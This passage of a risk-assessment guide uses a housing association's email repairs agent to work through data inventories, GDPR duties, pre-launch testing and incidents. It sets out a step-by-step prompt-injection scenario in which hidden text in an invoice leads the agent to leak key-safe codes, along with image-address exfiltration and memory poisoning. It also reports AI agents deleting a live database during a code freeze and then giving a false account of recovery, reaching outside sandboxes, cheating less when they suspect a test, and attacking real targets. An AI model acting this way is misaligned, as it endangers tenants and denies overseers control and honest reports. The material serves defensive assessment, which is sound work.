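| Categories | Names, addresses, faults, photographs, entry instructions | Names, disputes, allegations, compensation claims |
| Whose data | Tenants, relatives, carers, neighbours, contractors | Tenants, neighbours, named staff |
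| Sensitivity | Key-safe codes, some health details | Accusations of harassment, health details |
| Legal basis | Tenancy contract for tenants, legitimate interests for others; condition for health details unresolved | None for booking repairs |
| How access is granted | "Property Services" group | The same group, by accident |
| Does the task need it? | Open reports, yes; old reports, rarely | No |
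| Where it can flow | Model supplier, tenants, contractors, memory, logs | The same places |
| How long copies last | Memory, 30 days after the job; logs, 90 days | The same periods |
| Decision | Limit to open reports | Remove access before launch |

The entry on legal basis comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has separate EU and UK versions. An organization needs a lawful basis to process personal data, and a further condition for special category data, such as information about health or religion. A draft may list the legal basis as "unresolved", as long as someone resolves it before launch.

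Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 gives guidance for much of the inventory. B.4.3 and B.7.3 suggest documenting details such as provenance, categories, data rights and retention policies. Neither covers how a system gets access to data, although the data flow diagrams suggested in B.4.2 could show where the data goes afterwards.

Most decisions about access should depend on whether the agent needs the data for its task. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says organizations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". Some of the people the ICO consulted wanted users to choose an agent's data sources in advance and add more once it had proved reliable. Others preferred broad access from the start, because context helps an agent perform better. The second group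 has a point, since the repairs agent might well prioritize better if it knew who had already complained. But it doesn't need the complaints to do its task, and the ICO gives systems "connected to databases not needed for their tasks" as an example of poor implementation.

Access can also be narrower than a whole source. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of an agent that has to check whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the list, including every other guest's details, or it could ask the organizer whether that one person is on it. The repairs agent could likewise get a yes or no on whether a contractor's insurance is valid, without opening the contractor's file.

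Mailboxes are hard to inventory because emails have no separate field for health data. The AEPD recommends cataloguing such sources, with automated labelling where it helps. An assessor can start by reading a random sample, but should not rely on it alone. If 500 of a mailbox's 50,000 emails contain health details, a sample of 200 has about a 13% chance of including none of them. Searching the mailbox for words such as "hospital" and "wheelchair" would probably find some of those emails in a minute.

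### Old permissions and a better search

Many organizations have given staff more access than they need, and have avoided problems because nobody had time to read everything they could open. At one email a minute, a housing officer would need 833 hours, or about 22 working weeks, to read the repairs mailbox. An agent with the same permission can search it in seconds, so the time it takes to read the old emails no longer protects them.

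Outdated data can cause harm even without an attacker. In 2019, a housing officer emailed colleagues that nobody should visit flat 31 alone, because the tenant had threatened an engineer. That tenant left in 2021. An agent that searches for "flat 31" today could find the warning, require two engineers and delay a repair for the family now living there, who have never threatened anyone. The AEPD lists the use of obsolete information among the consequences of a poor access policy.

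The assessor should use the agent's account to search for material the agent should not be able to find, with terms such as "police", "password" and "disciplinary". If the agent works through each employee's account, its reach depends on who is using it, so the assessor should run the searches from the accounts with the widest access. These often belong to senior managers and to staff who have changed roles several times.

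### How reading turns into disclosure

Prompt injection can make an agent leak private data it has access to. Suppose a dishonest employee of a listed contractor wants to get into tenants' homes.

1. The employee emails an invoice to the repairs address. White text on the white page instructs the agent to put the entry details for this month's visits in its next job note.
2. The agent's program adds the invoice to the context, where the model receives it in the same stream of text as the association's own instructions.
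3. The model produces a call to search the mailbox for "key safe". The program runs the search, because the account may read the mailbox.
4. The results, with codes for 14 flats, enter the context.
5. The model books a routine visit with the contractor and writes the codes in the note. The employee reads them on the booking platform.

Every call is within the agent's permissions, and no tenant sees anything unusual. The second step is the hardest to fix. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) explains that language models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from, so they may follow one from a stranger's document.

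An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The first two are usually easy to spot, and a mailbox the public can write to provides both. Outward channels are easier to miss because they include much more than email. Willison mentions requests to other services, images the software loads and links a user clicks. In one technique the AEPD describes, the attacker gets the agent to load an image from the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the image's web address. The attacker then reads the text in the server's log.

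A good way to find the channels is to list everyone who can read anything the agent writes. For the repairs agent, that includes tenants who receive replies and contractors who receive orders and job notes. The project team may not have thought of a job note as external communication.

Breaking any one link stops the theft, but few controls break a link completely.

| Control | Link it removes | What remains |
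|---|---|---|
| Accept messages only from verified senders | Hostile text | Hijacked accounts and dishonest contractors |
| Open only the current tenant's emails | Other people's private data | That tenant's data |
| Send fixed templates to registered addresses | Email as a channel | Job notes |
| Replace free-text job notes with set options | Job notes as a channel | Unusual faults, which need a phone call |
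| Block images and links that the agent composes | Web requests as a channel | Email and job notes |
| Have a person approve each outgoing message | The channel, if the person reads carefully | Approval by habit |
| Filter out suspicious instructions | None reliably | Attacks that the filter misses |

The first control would not have stopped the dishonest employee, who works for a firm on the approved list. Opening only the current tenant's emails would have protected nearly all the codes. It also prevents many accidents, so it is the best choice here.

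Filters are the weakest control because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until it gets through. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. Later that year, Willison (2025) reported in *New prompt injection papers* that a team of 14 researchers had defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. A filter can still be worth having, but the assessor should not record any link as removed because of it.

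### The Rule of Two and its limits

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

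An agent that needs all three should operate only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. "Change state" means altering something, such as a booking or a file. Willison points out that this addition makes the rule broader than the trifecta, which covers only data theft.

The repairs agent has all three properties: it reads email from the public (A), opens private messages (B), and places orders (C). It would fail even with the approval step in its environment record, because an officer approves only the closing of reports. Meta would let the association keep A and B if a person checked outgoing messages or the agent wrote only to trusted recipients. The association could also keep B and C by restricting who can write to the agent, or A and C by removing the private data. An agent can sometimes switch configurations during a session, for example by browsing the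 web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule is useful for rejecting a design, but an agent that passes may still be unsafe. Willison, who likes the rule, objected on Hacker News (as simonw) that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", although untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. A hostile email could make such an agent book every available gas engineer for unnecessary visits, leaving none for a real leak. Meta has since changed the diagram, and one of the rule's authors described it as a minimum bar.

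An agent can also disclose data without any hostile text. For example, if two tenants named Patel live at number 12 in different buildings, the agent might send one of them the other's entry code. An agent with only B and C could make this mistake while obeying the rule. Meta says that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access it needs.

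The phrase "within a session" leaves another gap if the agent has long-term memory. On Monday, an agent with no access to private data reads a hostile invoice and saves a "note on invoicing" to its memory. On Tuesday, a new session with access to private data and an outward channel loads the note. Each session looks acceptable if the assessor treats the memory as trusted. The AEPD describes attacks that plant content in an agent's memory or wait for a later trigger, so the assessor should treat any memory written from outside material as untrustworthy input.

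The AEPD calls the rule a good starting point, but only a minimum and focused on cybersecurity. Data protection law also requires, for instance, that the data used to make a decision about someone be accurate and that the agent read only the data it needs. The old warning about flat 31 would be a problem no matter how well the agent resisted attacks.

### Inferences from joined sources

Two harmless sources can reveal something sensitive when an agent reads both. For example, a tenant asks by email for no visits on Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings, and a parking list for the same building shows a hospital transport vehicle outside on those mornings. Neither source mentions an illness, but an agent that has both could infer that the tenant is having dialysis.

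The ICO says organizations should assess whether an agent could infer and use special category data even when its purpose does not involve any. If it could, they need a lawful basis and the extra condition, and must make sure people know about the possibility. Alternatively, they can restrict the agent's ability to make such inferences, which the association can do most simply by keeping the parking list out of its reach. No assessor can predict every inference, but checking the sources in pairs, as with permissions, will catch the obvious ones.

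Inferences can also be wrong. The supposed dialysis patient might be a hospital driver who parks at home. The ICO imagines a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant's reliability from incorrect information. When an agent draws on many data sets, it is hard to find where an error came from and what it has affected.

### Memory, logs and the model supplier

An agent's memory can carry information from one person's case to another's. The AEPD distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one run of a task, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions and can include facts, past events and rules for doing the work. If all of it is kept in a single store, the model selects what is relevant. A tenant who asks how the plumber will get in might receive an answer based on what a neighbour told the agent last month.

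Someone could also collect information a little at a time, which the AEPD calls "model leakage". They might ask in separate messages whether anybody was home at flat 8 last Tuesday, which mornings suit that building, and whether the key safe is still by the door. Each answer seems harmless, but together they would show a burglar when the flat might be empty and where its key is kept.

The safest design gives each case its own memory and deletes it after a set period, but the agent then cannot learn from past cases. The association can keep much of this learning by storing "error 28 on this boiler usually means a faulty gas valve" without the tenant's name or address.

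Logs are harder to limit because investigators need some of the detail in them. The repairs agent's log of tool calls will contain the text of tenants' emails, so that text will be stored in a second place where different people can read it. B.6.2.8 recommends keeping logs for as long as the system's intended use requires, within the organization's retention policies. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text after 90 days and keep only times, message numbers and tool names for longer.

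The model supplier usually receives more data than the project team expects. Each time the program runs the model, it sends the whole context again. Suppose the agent runs the model eight times to handle one report and opens the tenant's email after the second run. Unless the program trims the context, it will send the email to the supplier six times. If the association uses the same supplier for several agents, the supplier's logs may combine information about a tenant that the association keeps separate.

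The AEPD suggests a zero-retention policy for such components, under which the supplier records the origin and type of each request but not its content. The inventory should cite the contract term that requires this, and state whether the supplier can train on the data and in which countries the supplier processes it. The agent's vendor and the model's supplier may be different companies with different terms.

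The inventory also shows whether the association could honour an erasure request. A tenant's email may survive in a memory entry, a log, a job note and the supplier's records after an officer deletes it from the mailbox. If nobody can find those copies, the association should fix that before launch.

### From the inventory to the people affected

The "whose data" entry starts the list of affected groups. For each source, the assessor can ask who wrote it, who it is about and who else appears in it. The assessor can then ask what would happen to each of them if the agent disclosed the information, got it wrong or combined it with other information.

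| Data | Person affected | Possible harm | Uses the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry instructions | A tenant's mother who lives in the flat | Burglary | No |
| Reports of leaks | The neighbour upstairs | The agent repeats an accusation as fact | No |
| Photographs of faults | Children in the background | A contractor receives their pictures | No |
| Job history | A contractor's engineer | Less work because of one old complaint | Perhaps |
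| Approval logs | Housing officers | Managers use response times to discipline them | Yes |

Most of these people never write to the agent, and some have no relationship with the association. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people do not know that an organization is using their information. An organization that gets people's data from someone else must generally give those people privacy information within a reasonable period. The mother in the first row cannot object to how the agent uses information about her routine if nobody has told her that the agent can access it.

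The response times in the last row help the association detect officers who approve requests without reading them, but they also record how fast each officer works. The AEPD warns that logs can turn into excessive surveillance of users. The association could report the times for the whole team and look at individual records only when a sample of approvals reveals a problem.

An inventory of the data the tool can reach does not show who is missing from it. Tenants who report faults by telephone do not appear in the mailbox, so an agent that ranks repairs by what it finds there may put their repairs last. The assessor has to find these people by looking at who needs repairs and how they request them.

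### The link to a data protection impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is the GDPR's process for examining the risks that processing personal data creates for people. The ICO says organizations must carry out a DPIA if they judge that deploying an agent will result in a high risk to people's information. The AEPD says that whether using an agent requires one depends on the type of agent and what the organization does with it. An organization that already has a DPIA should review it. The housing association would be unwise to do without one, because the mailbox contains entry codes and health details.

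The two regulators' texts carry different weight. The ICO published its report on 8 January 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), after promising in June 2025 to examine agents with industry. Inside Privacy notes that the report is expressly not guidance. Spain's AEPD followed with guidelines on 18 February, and IAPP described it as the first European data protection authority to publish such detailed guidance on the subject. The Spanish text is the more useful checklist, particularly on memory and logs.

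Because ISO/IEC 42001 allows discipline-specific assessments, the association can use its DPIA as the privacy part of the AI system impact assessment and avoid describing the mailbox twice. It should first check that the DPIA covers the agent's memory, the model supplier, the prompt injection path and everything the agent can reach.

A DPIA cannot replace the whole impact assessment, because it examines how personal data is processed. It can cover some physical harm, such as when the agent closes a tenant's email about a gas smell, because the agent has processed that tenant's data. But if a sensor reports a failed boiler in a shared plant room and the agent closes the alert as a duplicate, 40 flats would be left without heating. A DPIA could miss this risk because the alert contains no personal data.

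Effects on societies are also likely to fall outside it. The ICO's report excludes job losses, environmental impact, effects on competition and "collective disempowerment", and the AEPD's guidelines do not cover agents that process no personal data. Clause 6.1.4 still requires the association to consider such effects, including those on local tradespeople, even if the agent handles every tenant's data perfectly.

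## What controlled tests show about agentic tools

To estimate how often the repairs agent will close a gas report by mistake, follow an instruction planted by an outsider or go beyond its task, the housing association has to run it before launch on cases where the association already knows what should happen. Inspecting the agent's settings and data does not reveal these rates.

### From a test result to a likelihood

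A test result is only part of the realistic likelihood that Clause 6.1.2 requires. Suppose the agent misreads one in 100 emails about gas, the association receives 200 such emails a year, and the officer who approves the closing of reports catches half the mistakes. The association should then expect one dangerous closure a year. The agent's test measures only its 1% error rate. The number of emails comes from the mailbox's history, and the proportion of mistakes the officer catches must be tested separately.

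Likelihood is harder to estimate for attacks because a test can measure how often a planted instruction works, but not how many people will try to plant one.

Control A.6.2.4 covers the criteria for judging results. The guidance in B.6.2.4 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition recommends documenting evaluation criteria, such as acceptable error rates, and evaluating the system against them. According to the guidance, some uses can need lower error rates than others. It does not explicitly require the criteria to be set before the results are known, but criteria written afterwards are of little use because the team can fit them to the results. For example, a team that has seen four wrong bookings in 100 could easily convince itself that a 5% error rate had always been acceptable.

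B.6.2.6 recommends considering how well existing non-AI processes perform when setting criteria. If housing officers send the wrong tradesperson to 4% of jobs, an agent that does so for 3% of jobs is an improvement. The association can only make that comparison if someone has measured the officers' error rate.

### Prompt-injection tests

In most prompt-injection tests, the tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarizing an inbox, and hides an instruction in the material the agent will read. A program then checks whether the agent carried out the hidden instruction.

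AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs published in 2024, made this design widely available. It has 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, and 629 test cases that each pair a task with an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents of the time in fewer than 25% of cases.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. New attacks, developed with specialists from the institute's UK counterpart, raised the figure to 81%. Because the agent was the same, the earlier result mostly reflected the weakness of the old attacks. Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate, from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25.

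Current models do much better. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes test results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked against several models. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data or making unintended payments.

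| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Each figure is the probability that an attacker has succeeded at least once by that point. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest figure after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The choice of model can therefore change the risk by a factor of more than 20.

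The averages combine types of agent with very different results. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 4.1% of cases when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The repairs agent calls tools, but if the booking connector broke and the association let the agent click through the booking website instead, the 4.1% figure would be more relevant, even though the model had not changed.

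The gap was wider in older models. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

Safeguards around the model can matter as much as the model itself. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A company that builds a browser agent on the same model may not get the same safeguards, so it should find out which figure applies to its product.

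Suppliers also test different things. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, according to the same VentureBeat article. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the successor model had low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat. The rates were higher when attacks came through tools and outside content, which is the relevant route for an agent that reads strangers' invoices.

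Even scores on one benchmark can be hard to compare over time. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts when the model came out in July, while Anthropic reported 4.8% in September. By then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the difference. An assessor who uses a supplier's figure should also record its date.

### Tests of harmful and out-of-scope actions

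Other tests measure how agents respond to harmful requests. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests, such as writing surveillance software, and 61 permitted ones that looked sensitive. It ran each request ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious runs and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. On a separate set of 112 harmful tasks on a computer, including unauthorized data collection, it refused 85.7%.

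These tests ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so users may see more refusals. Without them, the model complied with about one in seven harmful computer tasks. The association should not rely on the model to refuse a housing officer who wants to search repair emails for signs of subletting, because that request sounds much more innocent than those in the test.

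Newer models do not always refuse malicious requests more often. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model had the highest rate of helping with permitted security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the models compared. An organization that upgrades for better performance could lose some protection against misuse.

An agent can also exceed its task without being asked to do anything wrong. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic tested this in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

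The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. The test deliberately left the agent a way into someone else's files, so the figure does not predict how often this will happen in real repair jobs. The result does suggest that an assessor who finds an unneeded password within the agent's reach should remove it rather than trust the model not to use it.

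Tests of destructive actions show a similar trend. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 0.8% for that model, down from 25% two generations earlier.

Agents seem especially likely to overstep when they cannot finish a task properly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of such cheating as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. Published rates of overstepping may be too low for the same reason.

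### Repeated tries and long tasks

An average success rate does not show whether an agent is consistent. If an agent gets 90% of emails right, it might fail on the same tenth of them every time, or fail on any email one time in ten. The first fault is easier to handle because the association can find the difficult kind of email and send it to a person, whereas the second could affect anyone.

Repeating each test case shows whether an agent succeeds consistently or only some of the time. τ-bench, which the company Sierra published in 2024, did this with simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half the tasks on a single try. In the retail setting, it succeeded on all eight tries for fewer than a quarter of the tasks. The model is now old, but the method is still useful.

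The results for Anthropic's 61 malicious coding requests also need to be broken down by request. A refusal rate of 90.3% over 610 runs means about 59 runs without a refusal. Those could come from six requests that nearly always got through, or from 59 requests that each got through once.

Small error rates matter more in longer tasks. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its probability of completing *k* steps without error is *pᵏ*.

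| Success at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

If steps were independent, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake in only about 37% of cases. Real steps are rarely independent. An agent may notice that it has opened the wrong report and correct itself, which raises the true success rate, or it may base the next nine steps on the wrong report, which lowers it. The association can test whole tasks instead of guessing which effect is stronger, then look at individual steps to find out why a task failed.

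### What a clean result leaves open

Even if the agent handles 300 test emails without failing, its true failure rate could be above zero, because a rare failure can easily be absent from a sample that size.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%, which is close to 3/*n* for all but very small samples. If the true rate were above the bound, more than 95% of such test series would include at least one failure.

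| Clean tests | Upper bound | Misread emails a year the test cannot rule out, at 120 emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 4,380 |
| 300 | 1% | 438 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 44 |

The last column shows the worst rates still compatible with the result, not a forecast. Even a demonstration with 30 good answers is compatible with up to 12 misread emails a day.

The upper bound on the failure rate rises if the test finds failures. It is about 4.7/*n* with one failure in *n* tests and about 6.3/*n* with two, so one failure in 300 tests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%.

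The same arithmetic can be used to assess suppliers' claims. The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If these count as 129 independent tests, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, which is a very good result but does not show that the agent is immune.

Test results are often not independent, even without an attacker. If a tester writes 30 emails and rewords each one ten times, the 300 results provide much less information than results from 300 separately written emails would. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test, so a perfect score on English emails doesn't show how the tool will handle emails in Polish.

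Published results for attacks show the same clustering. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time, and that at least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of series of ten and 63% of series of 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. They are lower probably because some scenarios resist nearly every attempt while others fail quickly. An organization whose setup resembles a weak scenario would face much more risk than the average.

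Attackers who adapt cause a more serious problem. In a fixed test, the attacks don't improve from one attempt to the next. A real attacker can see that a blunt instruction failed, try one that looks like a note from the repairs manager, and keep whatever works. Each attempt's chance of success then depends on the earlier ones, so the attempts are no longer independent. Once an attack works, the attacker can also send it to every landlord that uses the same agent.

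A 3/*n* bound from a fixed list of attacks therefore covers only attacks like those on the list. The rise from 11% to 81% in the AgentDojo tests shows what can happen when attackers go beyond the list. For planted instructions, a better measure is how long a skilled tester takes to succeed when allowed to revise the attack. If the tester fails after two days, the association knows roughly how much effort the agent has withstood. That result doesn't provide a percentage for the risk register, so the assessor should not make one up.

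### Why a supplier's results may not transfer

The guidance in B.6.2.6 recommends that performance assessments reflect actual operation and use "as closely as possible". A supplier's tests cannot reproduce the housing association's mailbox, contractor list and standing instructions.

The supplier's system can also differ from the buyer's in less obvious ways. In the Gray Swan test, safety classifiers redirected some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that this happened in 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the other 5,471, so the fallback had little effect on the results. But the score reported for Fable 5.1 was partly a score for Opus 4.8, and a buyer whose product has no such fallback is using a somewhat different system.

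The choice of attacks also favours models that nobody has targeted yet. Competitors in Gray Swan's contests tailor their attacks to the models in them, and those models then tend to do worse on the benchmark. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports only models that were not in the contests, so Fable 5.1's 1.0% is its rate against attacks developed for other models. Attackers who have had months to practise on Fable 5.1 may succeed more often.

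Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and released its successor ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Models that recognize tests

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A model may consider this possibility and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% is not the share of results that are wrong.

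Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion of being tested does affect its behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to detect test awareness from the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the reviewing system linked such awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is fair because an assessor needs to know whether the model would have behaved worse without the suspicion.

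*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that tempts a model to cheat. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and the author calls it very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test that the model recognizes could understate bad behaviour by a factor of almost five.

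Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence, even if the model seems to think nothing in the test is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied replications of a July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 had attacked people outside the exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Asking the repairs agent whether it would ever misuse a tenant's entry code therefore cannot replace a test.

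The association should give more weight to a failed behaviour test than to a passed one. Whether the model recognises that it is being tested probably matters less for plain mistakes. A model that does not know a "funny smell" in a kitchen could be gas will not learn this by suspecting a test, though the suspicion might make it more careful.

### The tests a deployer should run

The housing association needs to run its own tests, using the model version, instructions, connectors, permissions and memory settings it plans to use in deployment. It should run them on a copy of the mailbox and a practice version of the booking platform, with fictional tenants and no way for the tool to reach real ones. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe these tests or the numbers in the plan below.

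| Test | Cases | Criterion, written beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repairs | 300 past emails with altered names | No more wrong bookings than officers make on the same emails |
| Possible gas or carbon monoxide | 300 different messages, many of them vague | Every message reaches a person |
| Consistency | 30 emails, ten runs each | Same trade and urgency every time |
| Planted instructions | Emails, attachments and contractors' replies; a skilled tester has two days | No forbidden action takes effect |
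| Obstacles | 50 jobs that the agent cannot finish within its permissions | It stops and asks for help |
| Unusual but proper requests | 50 messages | It wrongly refuses no more than two |

The first test will not detect a small difference between the agent's error rate and the officers'. In 300 emails, error rates of 3% and 4% mean 9 and 12 mistakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would show if the agent is much worse than the people it replaces, which is the main thing to find out before launch.

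Few mailboxes contain 300 real reports of gas, so a gas engineer should help write the test messages. Some should mention headaches or a yellow boiler flame without using the word "gas". Others should be written in a second language, or put the report in the last line of a complaint about something unrelated, such as a fence.

The obstacle test is based on AISI's impossible task. For example, the booking platform might refuse every plumber, or a spending limit might block the only available part. B.6.2.6 supports this kind of test, as it notes that some assessments can require the controlled introduction of erroneous data. The last row tests for excessive suspicion, because an agent that treats every unusual email as an attack would pass the injection test but leave a tenant without heating.

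The tester should score each run from the bookings, orders and sent messages, not from the agent's account of what it did. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions inaccurately, which at first made correct findings of cheating look like grading errors. At two minutes per email, checking the 600 emails in the first two tests would take 20 hours of staff time.

The association can make a test harder to recognize by using real writing styles, ordinary account names and a mailbox full of irrelevant messages. It can also run some cases twice, with and without a line saying that the case is a test. If the agent behaves better with the line, the other results may be too favourable, because the agent may have recognized those tests too.

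The association can then let the agent read live emails for a few weeks and propose actions while staff do the work. This shows fairly well what the agent would choose on real cases. It shows less about how the agent reacts to the results of its own actions, because none of them take place. It also exposes real tenants' data to the agent, so the association must first settle the agent's access to that data and the legal basis for using it.

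When a system cannot meet its criteria, B.6.2.4 recommends reconsidering the intended use or managing the shortcomings. The team should not simply repeat a failed test until the agent passes. If the agent closes one of the 300 gas messages, for example, the association could add a separate filter that sends anything about smells, headaches or boilers to a person before the agent reads it. It should then test the filter with new messages, because a team that has studied the first 300 will tend to build a filter that fits them.

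The association should keep some test cases hidden from the project team and run them when the model, the instructions or a connector changes. A new model needs the full set of tests, even if its supplier reports better scores.

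## What incidents and records of deployed agents show

The tests in the housing association's plan cover only failures that somebody thought of in advance. Incident reports on deployed agents describe others that few people expected, and usage records show how closely people supervise agents in practice. The association can consult both before its own agent starts reading email.

The five cases below have different causes, and in some of them the model was only a small part of the problem.

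### Replit: a deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing it in a 12-day experiment. The agent could change the live database as well as the code under development. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the database despite a "code and action freeze", erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

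The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the lost data by hand. The coverage mentions no harm to the people in the records.

Most of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent doing development work had deleted data from a production database, and called it "unacceptable". NDTV says a "code base" was lost, but the post by Masad that it reproduces refers to the database. Many accounts repeat the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A model generated that explanation afterwards, in reply to questions, so it deserves no more weight than the false answer about the rollback.

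The permissions entry in an environment record would have shown an assessor that the agent could write to live data during development, and that the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. To address these weaknesses, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and worked on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

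The case also complicates the entry on recovery, because restoring an earlier state can remove good work and perhaps some of the evidence about what went wrong. According to a description that The Stack quotes, a Replit rollback reverses people's edits, database changes and the context of the AI conversation. If the housing association restored its booking platform to yesterday's state, it would lose the visits staff booked by telephone today.

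### EchoLeak: a leak without a known victim

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats they can open. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that an outsider could exploit by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email together with internal material, and its answer could leak private text through an image address. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

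Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers were affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that an attack was possible against a widely used product, but not how often anyone tried it. Part of the fault was specific to AI, since the model did not separate a stranger's instructions from the employee's question. The rest was an ordinary web security failure, since the software let the image request out.

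Copilot needed more than a light assessment, though a team might have given it one because it only reads and answers. Completing the "where it can flow" field of the data inventory would have shown the need, provided the assessor counted images as a way for data to leave. A customer could hardly have found the particular flaw and could not have repaired it, but could have limited the damage in advance by removing Copilot's access to files that employees did not need.

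### The AI Security Institute: real targets during a test

In late July 2026, AISI ran a security exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

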